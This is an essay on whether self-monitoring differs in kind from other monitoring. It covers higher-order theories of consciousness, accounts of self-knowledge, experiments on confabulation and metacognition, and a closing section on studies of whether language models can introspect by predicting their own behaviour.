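# Self-Inspection and Consciousness: Does Monitoring One's Own States Differ in Kind from Monitoring Anything Else?

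## What is self-inspection, and how could it be special?

Self-inspection is any activity by which a system gets information about its own states. People do it when they notice that they are anxious, judge how sure they are of an answer, or report that a light looks red. Philosophers are mainly interested in how it bears on knowledge and consciousness. Most philosophers since Descartes have believed that knowing one's own mind differs markedly from knowing the external world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003). On one family of theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious because the system that has it also represents, monitors or models that state. If one of these theories is right, representing its own states gives a system experience, which representing a rock could never do. If they are all wrong, self-inspection may be just another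 case of a system modelling a nearby part of the world.

"Experience" here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to smell coffee.

### A robot, a ball and a battery

Imagine a robot with a camera, a battery and a processor. It rolls into a room, and the processor records that a red ball is ahead, that the battery is at forty per cent, and that the camera is registering red.

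The ball reading is about the outside world. The battery and camera readings are both about the robot, so both could be called "self-awareness", but they are different kinds of state. The battery reading is a first-order state, meaning a state that represents the world or the body, because the charge in a battery is a physical quantity, like the colour of the ball, and does not represent anything. Hunger and pain are the human counterparts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* treats pain and internal touch like vision and hearing because they detect properties of the body, and whether they do so from inside the body does not matter. The camera reading represents something that is itself a representation. That makes it a higher-order state, meaning a state that represents another mental state (or, in a robot, the nearest thing to one, since the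 example does not require the robot to have a mind).

The two readings differ in what would make them false. If a white ball is under a red lamp, the reading about the ball is wrong, but the reading about the camera is still right because the camera is registering red. Human judgements divide in the same way, even where body and mind seem hard to separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) distinguishes the judgement that one's arms are crossed from the judgement that one has a feeling as though they were crossed, and only the second is about the mind.

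### Three things called consciousness

The word "conscious" has at least three uses, which the philosophers Rosenthal and Weisberg distinguish in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*. Creature consciousness is being awake and responsive rather than asleep or in a coma. Transitive consciousness is being aware of something. State consciousness is a property of mental states, not whole creatures, and is what separates a conscious perception or thought from an unconscious one.

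A mouse that stays in its hole because there is a cat outside is awake and aware of the cat. Rosenthal and Weisberg think its perception of the cat might still not be a conscious state. They suggest that lizards and frogs may be awake and perceiving for much of the day without ever being in a conscious state. This sounds odd, but it is hard to rule out if we accept that perceptions can be unconscious at all. A robot that is switched on and tracking a ball has rough analogues of being awake (creature consciousness) and being aware of something (transitive consciousness), but neither settles whether any of its states is conscious.

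The theories are about state consciousness, whose definition is disputed. The philosopher Ned Block introduced phenomenal consciousness as something that causal or functional terms cannot capture. Rosenthal and Weisberg object that a definition like this rules out any ordinary scientific explanation in advance. They prefer to start from the everyday idea that a conscious state is one its subject is aware of being in (the transitivity principle). A critic could make a similar objection to them, since their starting point puts awareness of one's own states into the definition without first arguing for it.

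### Perceiving without being aware of it

Why think that perceptions can be unconscious? Two examples do most of the work in the literature.

In 1968, the philosopher David Armstrong described the case of an absent-minded driver. Someone drives a familiar road while daydreaming or deep in conversation, then "comes to" and realises they remember nothing of the last few miles. They must have been seeing the road, or they would have crashed, but they seem not to have been aware of seeing it.

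In blindsight, damage to part of the primary visual cortex leaves patients apparently blind in a region of the visual field. When experimenters ask them to guess whether that region contains an X or an O, or whether a grating is horizontal or vertical, their guesses are remarkably accurate. Patients can reach for objects on the blind side with roughly 80 per cent or more of normal accuracy, and can even catch a ball thrown from there, while reporting that they see nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order theories also describes a patient, D.F., with damage to both temporal lobes. She performs at chance when asked how a slot is oriented, but almost normally when asked to post a letter through it.

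The driver is a weaker case than blindsight, because he may have experienced the whole road and forgotten it at once, or experienced it at the edge of attention. Blindsight is harder to explain that way, because patients deny seeing the stimulus while they are guessing correctly about it. Higher-order theorists conclude that the perception is present but awareness of it is missing. Some opponents reply that blindsight states are too coarse to count as perceptions and resemble unconscious beliefs. Others grant that they are perceptions, but say that conscious perceptions feed thought and belief while these only guide movement, a difference that involves no monitoring. A few philosophers hold that blindsight does have a phenomenal feel, to which the patient has no access. So blindsight makes a strong case that the brain can process a stimulus usefully without the person being aware that it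 is doing so, but leaves open whether the missing ingredient is a higher-order state.

The distinction between conscious and unconscious mental states became commonplace only fairly recently. In 1689 John Locke called consciousness the perception of what passes in one's own mind, and wrote of an "internal Sense" directed on the mind's operations. But Locke took all mental states to be conscious, so Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, does not count him as a higher-order theorist. Leibniz did draw the distinction, holding that minds are full of *petites perceptions* of which they are unaware. He thought other perceptions also involve "apperception", which he defined in 1714 as consciousness, or reflective knowledge, of an inner state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* retells his example of a wild boar that barely perceives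 a person until the person shouts, then apperceives him and charges. Scholars still disagree over whether Leibniz consistently allowed animals to apperceive. The sustained modern history begins with Armstrong, who proposed that the brain contains a scanner for its own mental states. In the philosopher Stoljar's summary, Armstrong treated sensation as a sort of perception of one's own body, introspection as a sort of perception of one's own mind, and a conscious state as one that is the target of this inner perception. On this view the battery reading is close to the camera reading, because the operation is much the same and only the object changes.

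### Monitoring, metacognition, introspection

Self-monitoring is the broadest term for what the robot is doing. It covers any process by which a system registers its own internal states, conscious or not, so both the battery gauge and the camera check count. Theories of consciousness are specifically about monitoring mental states.

Metacognition is assessing one's own cognition. The robot would have a simple version if it attached a confidence of 70 per cent to its judgement that the ball is red. People do the same when they rate how sure they are of an answer.

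Introspection is deliberate, conscious attention to one's own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection gives three conditions that nearly all philosophers accept: it yields judgements about the mind, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on now or was going on a moment ago. Philosophers dispute whether it must also be direct, whether it must detect a state that already existed rather than create one in the act of reporting it, and whether it must take effort. The effort condition matters most here, because parts of the brain may continually monitor other parts, and most philosophers would not call that introspection. Armstrong would not have accepted this condition, because he held that experience requires inner monitoring and is more or less constant, so the monitoring must be constant too.

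Rosenthal argues that the awareness in higher-order theories is not metacognition, because one can be aware of a cognitive state without being able to assess it, and people sometimes monitor states of which they are wholly unaware. His example of such monitoring is someone who gives up on a problem and later suddenly thinks of the solution. He infers that there must have been unconscious thinking, and that something was checking its steps for relevance. The point about assessment is persuasive, but the example is less so, since a solution might surface just because it crossed some threshold of strength, with nothing tracking the steps. If Rosenthal is right, confidence ratings measure something other than the awareness his theory needs, and an experimenter who uses them to test the theory needs an argument connecting the two.

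On most higher-order theories, the higher-order state is usually unconscious, so it is not usually an act of introspection either. If it had to be conscious, it would need a third-order state to make it so, and this could lead to a regress. On these theories, introspection is the special case in which a person becomes aware of the higher-order state.

### Necessary, sufficient, identical

"Consciousness depends on self-monitoring" can mean several things, and different evidence bears on each.

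If monitoring is necessary for consciousness, no state is conscious unless the system monitors it, and a single unmonitored experience would refute this. If monitoring is sufficient, every monitored state is conscious, and a single monitored but unconscious state would refute this. The identity claim, that being conscious just is being monitored in the right way, is stronger than both together. Two properties can always occur together and still be distinct, like having a heart and having kidneys. So even a perfect correlation between monitoring and experience would not establish identity, because monitoring could cause experience or some third thing could cause both.

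Higher-order theorists usually begin by claiming that higher-order representation is necessary for consciousness, then go on to claim something like identity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general formula, for a state to be phenomenally conscious is for it to attract, or to be apt to attract, a higher-order representation "of a certain sort". Without that qualification, a patient who works out in a session with a psychiatrist that he wants to kill his boss would thereby make the desire phenomenally conscious, even though he may feel nothing of the kind. Higher-order theorists therefore add that the awareness must not rest on conscious inference. The robot's camera reading meets that condition, so anyone who wants to deny that it produces experience needs a further restriction, or has to say that the camera's state was never a mental state. Each restriction makes it easier to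 defend the claim that such monitoring is sufficient for consciousness, but shifts some of the explaining from monitoring itself to whatever the restriction adds.

### Four ways of differing in kind

The question whether self-inspection differs in kind from inspecting anything else is really four questions:

- Route: does a system reach its own states by a method that it cannot use on anything else?
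- Reliability: are its judgements about its own states less prone to error than its other judgements?
- Logic: do judgements about oneself have a structure that excludes certain errors, however good or bad the mechanism behind them?
- Power: does inspecting a state make that state conscious?

The route by which people know their own states is easy to confuse with the reliability of that knowledge, because the phrase "privileged access" often covers both. Broadly, the phrase means access to one's own states that an equally informed outside observer lacks. In *Knowing What I Want*, the philosopher Alex Byrne calls a special route "peculiar access" and keeps the word "privileged" for reliability. For example, I find out about your itch by watching you scratch, seeing the insect bite or asking you. As Byrne observes in *Introspection and Evidence*, I need none of that to know about my own itch,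 and the method I use for my own is useless for anyone else's.

Philosophers used to make very strong claims about the reliability of self-inspection. Infallibility is the claim that one cannot be mistaken in believing that one is in a certain mental state, and self-intimation is the claim that one cannot be in such a state without knowing it. Few philosophers now defend either for all mental states. Byrne gives the case of Pam, who has a colleague's name on the tip of her tongue. She recalls on the train home that he is called Andy, which shows that she already believed it, but while the name escaped her she was in no position to know that she did. The surviving claim is that judgements about one's own current states, reached in the usual way, are more likely to amount to knowledge than judgements about other people's states or one's surroundings.

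Having a special route to one's own mental states does not make a person especially reliable about them. People have a way of telling that they are depressed or anxious that nobody else can use, but Byrne thinks that they are not especially good at it. He also gives the example of knowing that one knows that John Ford directed *The Searchers*. This requires more to be true than knowing that Ford directed it, so there is more room for error, even though the person has a special route to their own knowledge. Reliability is also possible without a special route. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-knowledge, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that people know themselves somewhat better than others do mainly because they are always around to observe their own behaviour, so an observer who had followed them everywhere would know them as well as they know themselves.

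The logical difference concerns who a judgement is about. If I think my neighbour is kind, I may be wrong about the kindness, or I may have mistaken the mailman for my neighbour. If I think I feel angry, I may be wrong about the anger, but I can hardly be right that someone feels angry and wrong about who it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* traces this "immunity to error through misidentification" to Sydney Shoemaker, who supported it with a regress argument. Suppose every thought about oneself required first identifying oneself as the person with some feature. The thought "I am the person with that feature" is also about oneself, so it would require another identification, and so on forever. Some thoughts about oneself must therefore require no identification.

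Suppose the robot stands in front of a mirror among ten identical robots, each with a lamp that lights when its camera registers red. It could see a lit lamp in the mirror and mistake another robot for itself. When it uses the signal from its own camera, it doesn't have to work out which robot it is.

This immunity is compatible with poor reliability, since I may be very bad at telling anger from fear and still never wonder whose feeling it is. It may also extend beyond thoughts about the mind. Gareth Evans argued that the thought that my legs are crossed, which is first-order, can be just as immune. Shoemaker had earlier claimed that only thoughts about one's mental life are immune in all circumstances, while other thoughts are immune only in some, and philosophers still dispute that distinction. If Evans is right, the immunity applies to the battery reading as much as to the camera reading,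 so it cannot be what makes higher-order states special.

The power to make a state conscious is independent of these features. Suppose the robot's camera reading arrives by a wire used for nothing else, is never wrong, and cannot be about the wrong robot. Someone who explains consciousness in first-order terms can accept all of this and still deny that the reading adds any experience. Those who think higher-order states do make experience need not think those states are accurate. Rosenthal cites change blindness, in which people fail to notice a large change in what they are looking at. They can be aware of seeing an object as it was before the change while their visual system is already registering it as it is after. In his view, the higher-order state determines how things seem to the person, even when it gets the first-order state wrong.

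## Do people know their own minds differently from other minds?

Suppose a friend asks Maria whether she thinks it will rain tomorrow. She can answer at once, without watching her own behaviour for clues. If the friend asks whether Maria's brother thinks it will rain, she has to remember what he said or notice whether he has taken in the washing. Both answers attribute a belief to someone, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether she reaches them through different mental processes.

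Byrne divides accounts of self-knowledge into economical and extravagant ones. An economical account uses only capacities, such as perception, memory and inference, that people need anyway for learning about other things. An extravagant account adds a capacity that works only on one's own mind. An economical account can still allow people a special way of knowing their own minds, because they may be able to use an ordinary capacity on themselves in a way that would fail on anyone else.

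### An inner scanner

Armstrong's inner scanner, which he compared to perception, is the classic extravagant account. The scanner is causally linked to the states it detects, and that link can fail. Only its wiring confines the scanner to its owner's mind, so Armstrong accepted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that it could in principle be connected to someone else's. If Maria's scanner were connected to her brother's beliefs, she would know them without inference, by a kind of telepathy. On this view, people have a way of knowing their own minds that nobody else has, but only because of how they happen to be built.

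Introspection resembles perception only in some respects. It has no sense organ, and, as Shoemaker pointed out, nobody thinks we become aware of our beliefs by having sensations of them.

Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, proposed a scanner that needs no such sensations. In their model, the mind stores beliefs in one box and desires in another, where a "box" is a group of states that behave alike. A monitoring mechanism copies a representation such as "it will rain" from the belief box, adds "I believe that" to the front, and puts the result back in the belief box. For desires, it adds "I want" instead. The mechanism is extravagant in Byrne's sense because it does nothing else, but it is about as simple as a mechanism could be. Nichols (2000), in *The Mind's "I" and the Theory of Mind's "I"*, compares it to a perceptual module because it is fast, dedicated to one task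 and incapable of general reasoning.

Nichols and Stich apply the proposal to beliefs, desires, intentions and imaginings. They are much less confident about perceptual states, which may need more complicated monitors of their own. The proposal also covers only how people detect their own states, not how they reason about them. To work out why she took an umbrella, or what she will want next week, Maria has to use the same understanding of psychology that she applies to her brother.

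### Mindreading turned on oneself

Psychologists call the attribution of mental states to other people "mindreading". In 1994 the developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff argued that people read their own minds in the same way. In their view, children gradually build a theory of how minds work and apply it to everyone, including themselves, and the impression of seeing one's own mind directly is an illusion.

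If Maria could apply this theory only to her behaviour and background knowledge, she could not sit still in a chair and say what she was thinking about. People plainly can do this, and a longer version of Nichols and Stich's *Reading One's Own Mind* describes experiments in which researchers checked such reports. In one, people thought aloud while multiplying 36 by 24, so researchers could compare what they said with the steps the problem requires. In another, people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. They then reported having run through part of the alphabet in their heads, and their reaction times correlated with the number of letters they recalled. These reports concern conscious thoughts that people are having or have just had, which they could not have inferred from any visible behaviour.

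Gopnik suggested that people may also detect a vague inner "Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich reply that they have no serious idea what this is, or how anyone could learn from it that she wants to spend Christmas in Paris. They add that if people could consult their beliefs and desires directly, they would not need a theory to identify them.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers later gave a more definite answer, the interpretive sensory-access theory. He thinks that a single mindreading faculty evolved for dealing with other people, and that humans came to use it on themselves. The faculty receives only sensory information, but in one's own case this includes inner speech, visual imagery and bodily feelings. It can therefore register an itch or a mental image without interpretation. Beliefs and decisions are not sensory, so it has to infer them. The theory is consistent with the alphabet experiment,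 because someone who silently recites letters can "hear" them.

An example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor shows why people might need inference to know their own minds. Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" run through her mind. She knows that she had the thought, but not whether it expresses a wish for a second child or is just an idle daydream. So she imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she does want another child. In 2025 the philosopher Salje defended a similar account, on which people come to understand a half-formed thought by trying to put it into words. Both accounts are convincing for states that are hard to make out, but it is less obvious that Maria interprets anything when she says she expects rain.

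### Looking outward

Gareth Evans noticed that people often answer questions about their beliefs without turning their attention inward. If someone asked him whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would think about armies and governments, just as he would if asked whether there would be one.

Byrne turns this observation into a rule of inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-knowledge sets out:

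- Premise: *p*.
- Conclusion: I believe that *p*.

Inferring that you believe something from the fact that it is true is a terrible argument by ordinary standards, since nobody believes most facts. But a person can reason from a premise only if she believes it, so anyone who follows the rule reaches a true conclusion. This holds even if the premise is false. If Maria is wrong that it will rain tomorrow, she is still right that she believes it will. The rule doesn't work for other people's beliefs, because the fact that it will rain is poor evidence that her brother thinks so. Byrne thereby explains why people have a special and unusually reliable way of knowing their own beliefs, using only inference and the concept of belief, which makes his the clearest economical account. Transparency accounts, which start from Evans's observation, have become some of the more promising accounts of self-knowledge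 over the last two decades, according to the Blog of the APA (2025).

Byrne extends the approach to experience in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). When people try to introspect their experience of a blue mug, he argues, they seem to find only the mug and its blueness, and no second object that could be the experience. If so, they must learn that they are having an experience by attending to what it presents. A defender of an inner scanner could reply that the scanner produces judgements rather than something to look at, so failing to find the experience as an object does not rule out the scanner.

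The most serious objection to Byrne's rule, I think, is that considering the question may create a belief instead of revealing one. If Maria had no view about a third world war until someone asked, following the rule gives her a view, which she then correctly reports, but she does not learn what she believed a minute earlier. She cannot avoid this by resolving not to draw new conclusions, because she would first have to know which conclusions she had already drawn. The philosopher Matthew Boyle objects that the inference should look unreasonable to the person making it, however reliable it is. The rule also fails to cover partial confidence. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of rain does not accept "it will rain" as a premise, so the rule must be modified before she can use it to work out how sure she is.

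### Could a rational person be blind to her own beliefs?

Shoemaker thought that inner-sense theories, which hold that we know our own minds by a kind of perception, were wrong in principle. Reason does not depend on any particular sense; blind people, for example, can be perfectly rational. So if we perceived our own beliefs, there could be a rational person who lacked that ability. This "self-blind" person would have ordinary beliefs and understand what a belief is, but could learn about his own beliefs only by the methods he uses on other people. Shoemaker argued that such a person is impossible, and concluded that self-knowledge is not a kind of perception.

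To show this, Shoemaker imagined a self-blind man called George. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Shoemaker argues that George is too rational to give himself away by saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is". G. E. Moore had observed that such a sentence is absurd to assert, even though it could be true, and George would see this. If someone asks George whether he believes that it is raining, he will see that a person who takes it to be raining should answer yes. He can also tell others what he believes when they need to cooperate. George therefore behaves exactly like someone who knows his own beliefs, and Shoemaker sees no reason left to call him blind. If George did make absurd assertions, or watched himself take aspirin without grasping that he was in pain, he would not be fully rational, and so would not be the man Shoemaker imagined.

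Shoemaker also argued that rational people remove inconsistencies among their beliefs, and that they need to know what they believe to do this. The natural objection, given in another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that the brain might remove the inconsistencies automatically, without the person knowing. The reply is that people also do things to resolve a conflict, such as running another experiment, and that only beliefs about their own beliefs could make sense of these actions. I doubt this. A cook whose thermometer reads 80 degrees while the water is boiling can think "either the thermometer is broken or this isn't plain water" and fetch another thermometer, without thinking about her own beliefs.

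Amy Kind pointed out in 2003 that even if Shoemaker is right that every rational creature can know its own beliefs, this leaves open how it knows them. Perhaps every rational creature has an inner sense and would not count as rational without one. An inner-sense theorist who accepts this can still hold that we know our beliefs through an inner scanner, but must give up the idea that a rational creature could lack the scanner, as it could lack sight.

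George's method creates a different difficulty for Shoemaker. George decides whether to say that he believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining, as Evans described. So he may escape self-blindness only because anyone who can think about the weather and has the concept of belief can use this method. If so, the argument supports Byrne's economical account at least as well as Shoemaker's own view that, in a suitably equipped rational creature, believing something partly consists in believing that one believes it.

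The argument also applies best to beliefs that are available for reasoning. Pam, who could not recall her colleague's name, had a belief she could not report, and this does not make her irrational. Hilary Kornblith and Quassim Cassam have questioned whether people are as rational as arguments like Shoemaker's require. So I think Shoemaker helps explain why self-knowledge comes so easily to a thinker who can already reason about the world, but does not rule out a causal mechanism for it.

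### Explaining one's own choices

Most of the psychological evidence that people can be wrong about themselves concerns the causes of their behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which experimenters asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and when the experimenters asked about position, virtually all of them denied that it had mattered.

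In an earlier experiment, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a placebo and told them it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach. These people tolerated stronger electric shocks, apparently because they blamed the pill for what they were feeling. Most denied that the pill had made any difference.

Nisbett and Wilson also gave observers only a description of the situation and asked what would influence someone in it. The observers guessed much the same reasons as the participants had given. This match is more direct evidence of how participants arrived at their reasons than their errors are, because an inner scanner could make errors too. If participants had been consulting a private record of what caused their behaviour, they should have done better than the observers, who had no such record. The match suggests that both groups were drawing on the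 same common-sense ideas about why people do things.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even including those they said afterwards they had suspected. Many gave reasons that fitted only the face in their hand. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

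This "choice blindness" shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but not that they misreport what they currently feel. Someone asked why he preferred a face may look at the photograph and describe what he likes about it, and he may really like the earrings. On this interpretation, he is wrong about a choice he made seconds ago and about its cause, but right about his present reaction.

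The most vivid cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient, P.S., whose left hemisphere saw a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. His right hand picked a chicken from a set of pictures, and his left hand picked a shovel. Speech came from the left hemisphere, which had no information about the snow. P.S. explained without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

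The case of P.S. does not refute Nichols and Stich, because the relevant state was on the other side of the cut, where a monitoring mechanism could not have helped him. In their view, healthy people in the experiments detect their mental states well enough but make mistakes in reasoning about which of them caused what, and everyone agrees that causal reasoning of this kind uses a theory. Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the original argument was wrong about behaviour that the "conscious self" causes, where people do have privileged access to the causes. But Carruthers can still appeal to P.S., who noticed no difference between guessing why he had acted and knowing why. If interpretation can feel like direct knowledge to him, the feeling of directness is poor evidence that Maria isn't interpreting herself when she says what she believes.

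### Children's knowledge of themselves

If people use one theory to understand their own minds and other people's, children of any given age should be equally good at both. Gopnik and Meltzoff thought they were. In their summary of the evidence, children under three can already attribute pretence, imagination and simple perception to themselves and others. Children begin to attribute desires between three and four, and false beliefs at around four.

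The usual false-belief test uses a candy box that turns out to contain pencils. Three-year-olds tend to say that someone who has never looked inside will think it contains pencils. They also tend to answer wrongly when asked what they themselves thought was in the box before it was opened. But this second question is about a belief they have just given up, so it tests how children reconstruct a past belief. A child could fail it and still be perfectly able to report what she believes now.

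Nichols argues that children's ability to attribute mental states to themselves doesn't match their ability to attribute them to others. Children can attribute knowledge and ignorance to themselves before they can attribute them to others, and there is some evidence that the same is true of false beliefs. He also cites an experiment in which an adult tasted crackers with a look of disgust and broccoli with a look of pleasure. Fourteen-month-olds still offered her crackers, which they preferred themselves, while eighteen-month-olds took account of her expression. Nichols concludes that the younger children know their own preferences and project them onto others, and so don't need a theory of other minds to know their own.

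The cracker experiment seems to me weaker than he thinks. A child who likes crackers may simply treat them as the nice food and hand them over without thinking about her own liking for them. The evidence about knowledge and ignorance is better, because there the child has to say something about her own state. But the monitoring theory is hard to refute with this kind of evidence. Nichols and Stich allow that children sometimes use their theory of mind on themselves instead of the monitor, so they can explain a child's errors about herself as well as her successes.

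### Confidence and mindreading

Studies of autism also test whether people read their own minds and other minds with the same faculty. Many autistic people do poorly on mindreading tasks, so if there is one faculty, they should also have trouble reading themselves. Early results went against this. Nichols cites experiments by Farrant and colleagues, who asked autistic children how they had memorised a list of numbers. The researchers expected them to do worse than other children but found no significant difference. One autistic child explained that instead of "six, eight" you could put "68". The question tested whether children could report a strategy they had just used, not whether they could judge how well it had worked.

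Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues (2020) tested that second ability in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*. The participants were 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents, aged about 13 on average. They saw two patches on a screen, chose which was lighter or had more dots, and then said whether they were confident. In a separate betting task, they chose a triangle for a high stake or a circle for a low one. The payoffs were the same in both tasks, but the betting instructions never mentioned confidence.

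In a second experiment, 160 students did one of the two tasks, and half of them had to read minds at the same time, by listening to short recorded phrases and choosing the word that best described the speaker's state of mind. If people judge their own confidence with the same faculty they use to read minds, reading minds should interfere with the confidence task. A third experiment tested whether any second task would interfere. New participants did the confidence task while judging only whether the speaker was male or female, either from the original recordings or from sentences that actors spoke in a neutral voice with the words in reverse order.

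The researchers measured how well confidence or bets separated right answers from wrong ones, then divided this by how well the person could tell the patches apart. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence was about as informative as expected from their performance.

| Participants | Confidence task | Betting task |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children and adolescents | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| Non-autistic children and adolescents | 1.45 | 0.60 |
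| Students with no second task | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| Students judging a speaker's state of mind | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| Adults judging a speaker's sex, original recordings | 1.02 | not tested |
| Adults judging a speaker's sex, reversed sentences | 1.73 | not tested |

Autistic participants did worse on the confidence task but not on the bets. The same was true of students who were doing a mindreading task at the same time. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that judging one's own confidence shares resources with mindreading. They also suggest that betting does not require people to represent their own uncertainty, because an easy choice feels good and that feeling makes a high stake attractive. Comparative psychologists have used similar bets as evidence that monkeys monitor their own uncertainty, so this explanation would weaken that evidence too.

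The figure of 0.02 exaggerates how weakly the students' confidence tracked their accuracy. Its standard deviation was 3.98, and a ratio like this can take extreme values for anyone who could barely tell the patches apart. Dividing the group averages instead gives a fall from about 1.3 to about 0.9. The control conditions are also less decisive than they first appear. The closest match to the mindreading task was judging the speaker's sex from the same recordings, and the data were only 1.4 times as likely if these two conditions differed as if they did not. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between changing emotion words may simply be harder than answering "male" or "female" every time, in which case general mental effort could explain the result.

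*Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019), from the same laboratory, complicates this. It used bets to measure metacognition and found that autistic adults were as accurate as comparable non-autistic adults, though slower. Carpenter and colleagues also found, in students and in the general population, that people with more autistic traits were less accurate in their bets. A defender of the single faculty could say that bets don't measure metacognition, but then the result about autistic traits can't count as evidence for a shared faculty either.

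Brain imaging gives the shared-faculty view some further support. Vaccaro and Fleming (2018), in *Thinking about thinking*, combined 47 studies, with 2,215 participants, in which people made judgements about their own memory or decisions. They compared the map of brain activity from these studies with one for thinking about other people's minds, and found overlap in two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain's midline. The overlap was only partial, since the temporoparietal junction, which earlier meta-analyses had identified as central to thinking about others, was not among the eight regions consistently active across the 47 studies.

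A shared region also need not mean a shared process, since one region can support several processes. In most of the studies that Vaccaro and Fleming combined, researchers measured activity that rises or falls with people's confidence. Only 11 studies tested how well confidence tracks accuracy, and the results for those were inconclusive. So the imaging gives little information about the ability that Nicholson and colleagues measured.

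The behavioural and imaging studies both concern judgements about whether an answer was right, which people can base partly on how easy the question felt. The studies don't show how Maria knows that she expects rain. A copying mechanism or Byrne's rule would give her that knowledge without her estimating her own performance.

### Current sensations

None of these experiments directly tests whether people know what they are feeling now, which is where many philosophers think self-knowledge differs most from other knowledge. On acquaintance theories, which go back to Bertrand Russell and arguably to Descartes, a person who attends to an itch is aware of the itch itself, with no causal process in between that could go wrong. Someone who seems to see a tree may be hallucinating, but there seems to be no such gap between an itch and how it feels. Awareness of the itch would then be possible only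 while there was an itch, whereas any ordinary instrument can give a reading when what it measures is absent.

William James objected in 1884 that contact with a sensation is not yet knowledge of it, because one must still classify it as, say, pain or cold. Acquaintance theorists have two main replies. Some say that a person can attend to the feeling and think of it simply as "this quality", without any other description. Others follow Russell in saying that acquaintance is a form of knowledge even before any classification. Neither reply rules out error in judging that the feeling is an itch rather than a tickle, and most acquaintance theorists accept that people can have false beliefs about their experiences.

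Researchers can't easily find out how often such judgements are wrong. They can count how many swapped photographs people miss, but they have no independent record of an itch. A brain scan can help only if someone has already matched scans to people's reports, so the test of introspection itself relies on introspection. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the problem of calibration. In 2007 the psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel published a joint study of one person's reports of her experience at random moments. After going through the reports in detail, Hurlburt was still optimistic about the reliability of introspection and Schwitzgebel was still sceptical.

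## Do language models have access to themselves that observers lack?

A language model's reports about itself are easier to check than a person's reports of their sensations. A language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, and researchers can record every number it computes. These numbers, called activations, are the nearest thing it has to inner states. So researchers can ask a model about its activations and check its answers against the record.

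A model's answers about itself prove very little on their own. Its training text is full of people describing their thoughts and feelings, so it can produce fluent descriptions of an inner life without drawing on its internal states. Even when an answer is true, the model may have learned it in training. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself a transformer (the standard design for these networks) for this reason. A model can also draw conclusions about itself from what it has already written, but observers can read that text too.

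Researchers use two tests. The first is whether the model reports facts about itself better than another model that has the same outside information. The second is whether changing one of the model's internal states changes its report of that state.

### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known comparison, *Looking Inward* (2024), used models that newer ones have long surpassed. Binder, Chua and colleagues counted a model as introspecting if it could report a fact about itself that nobody could derive from its training data. They asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour, and the models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second character of its response.

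Before further training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new sets of prompts. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6 per cent of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the advantage. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

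Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour to test whether its predictions about itself would change too. They trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not on any new questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model reciting memorised facts about itself should have kept describing the old behaviour.

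The ability was narrow. The trained models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be favourable. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, such as changing an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?". Llama correctly predicted its own sycophancy 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 76.5 per cent of the time.

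### Comparing a model with its near-copies

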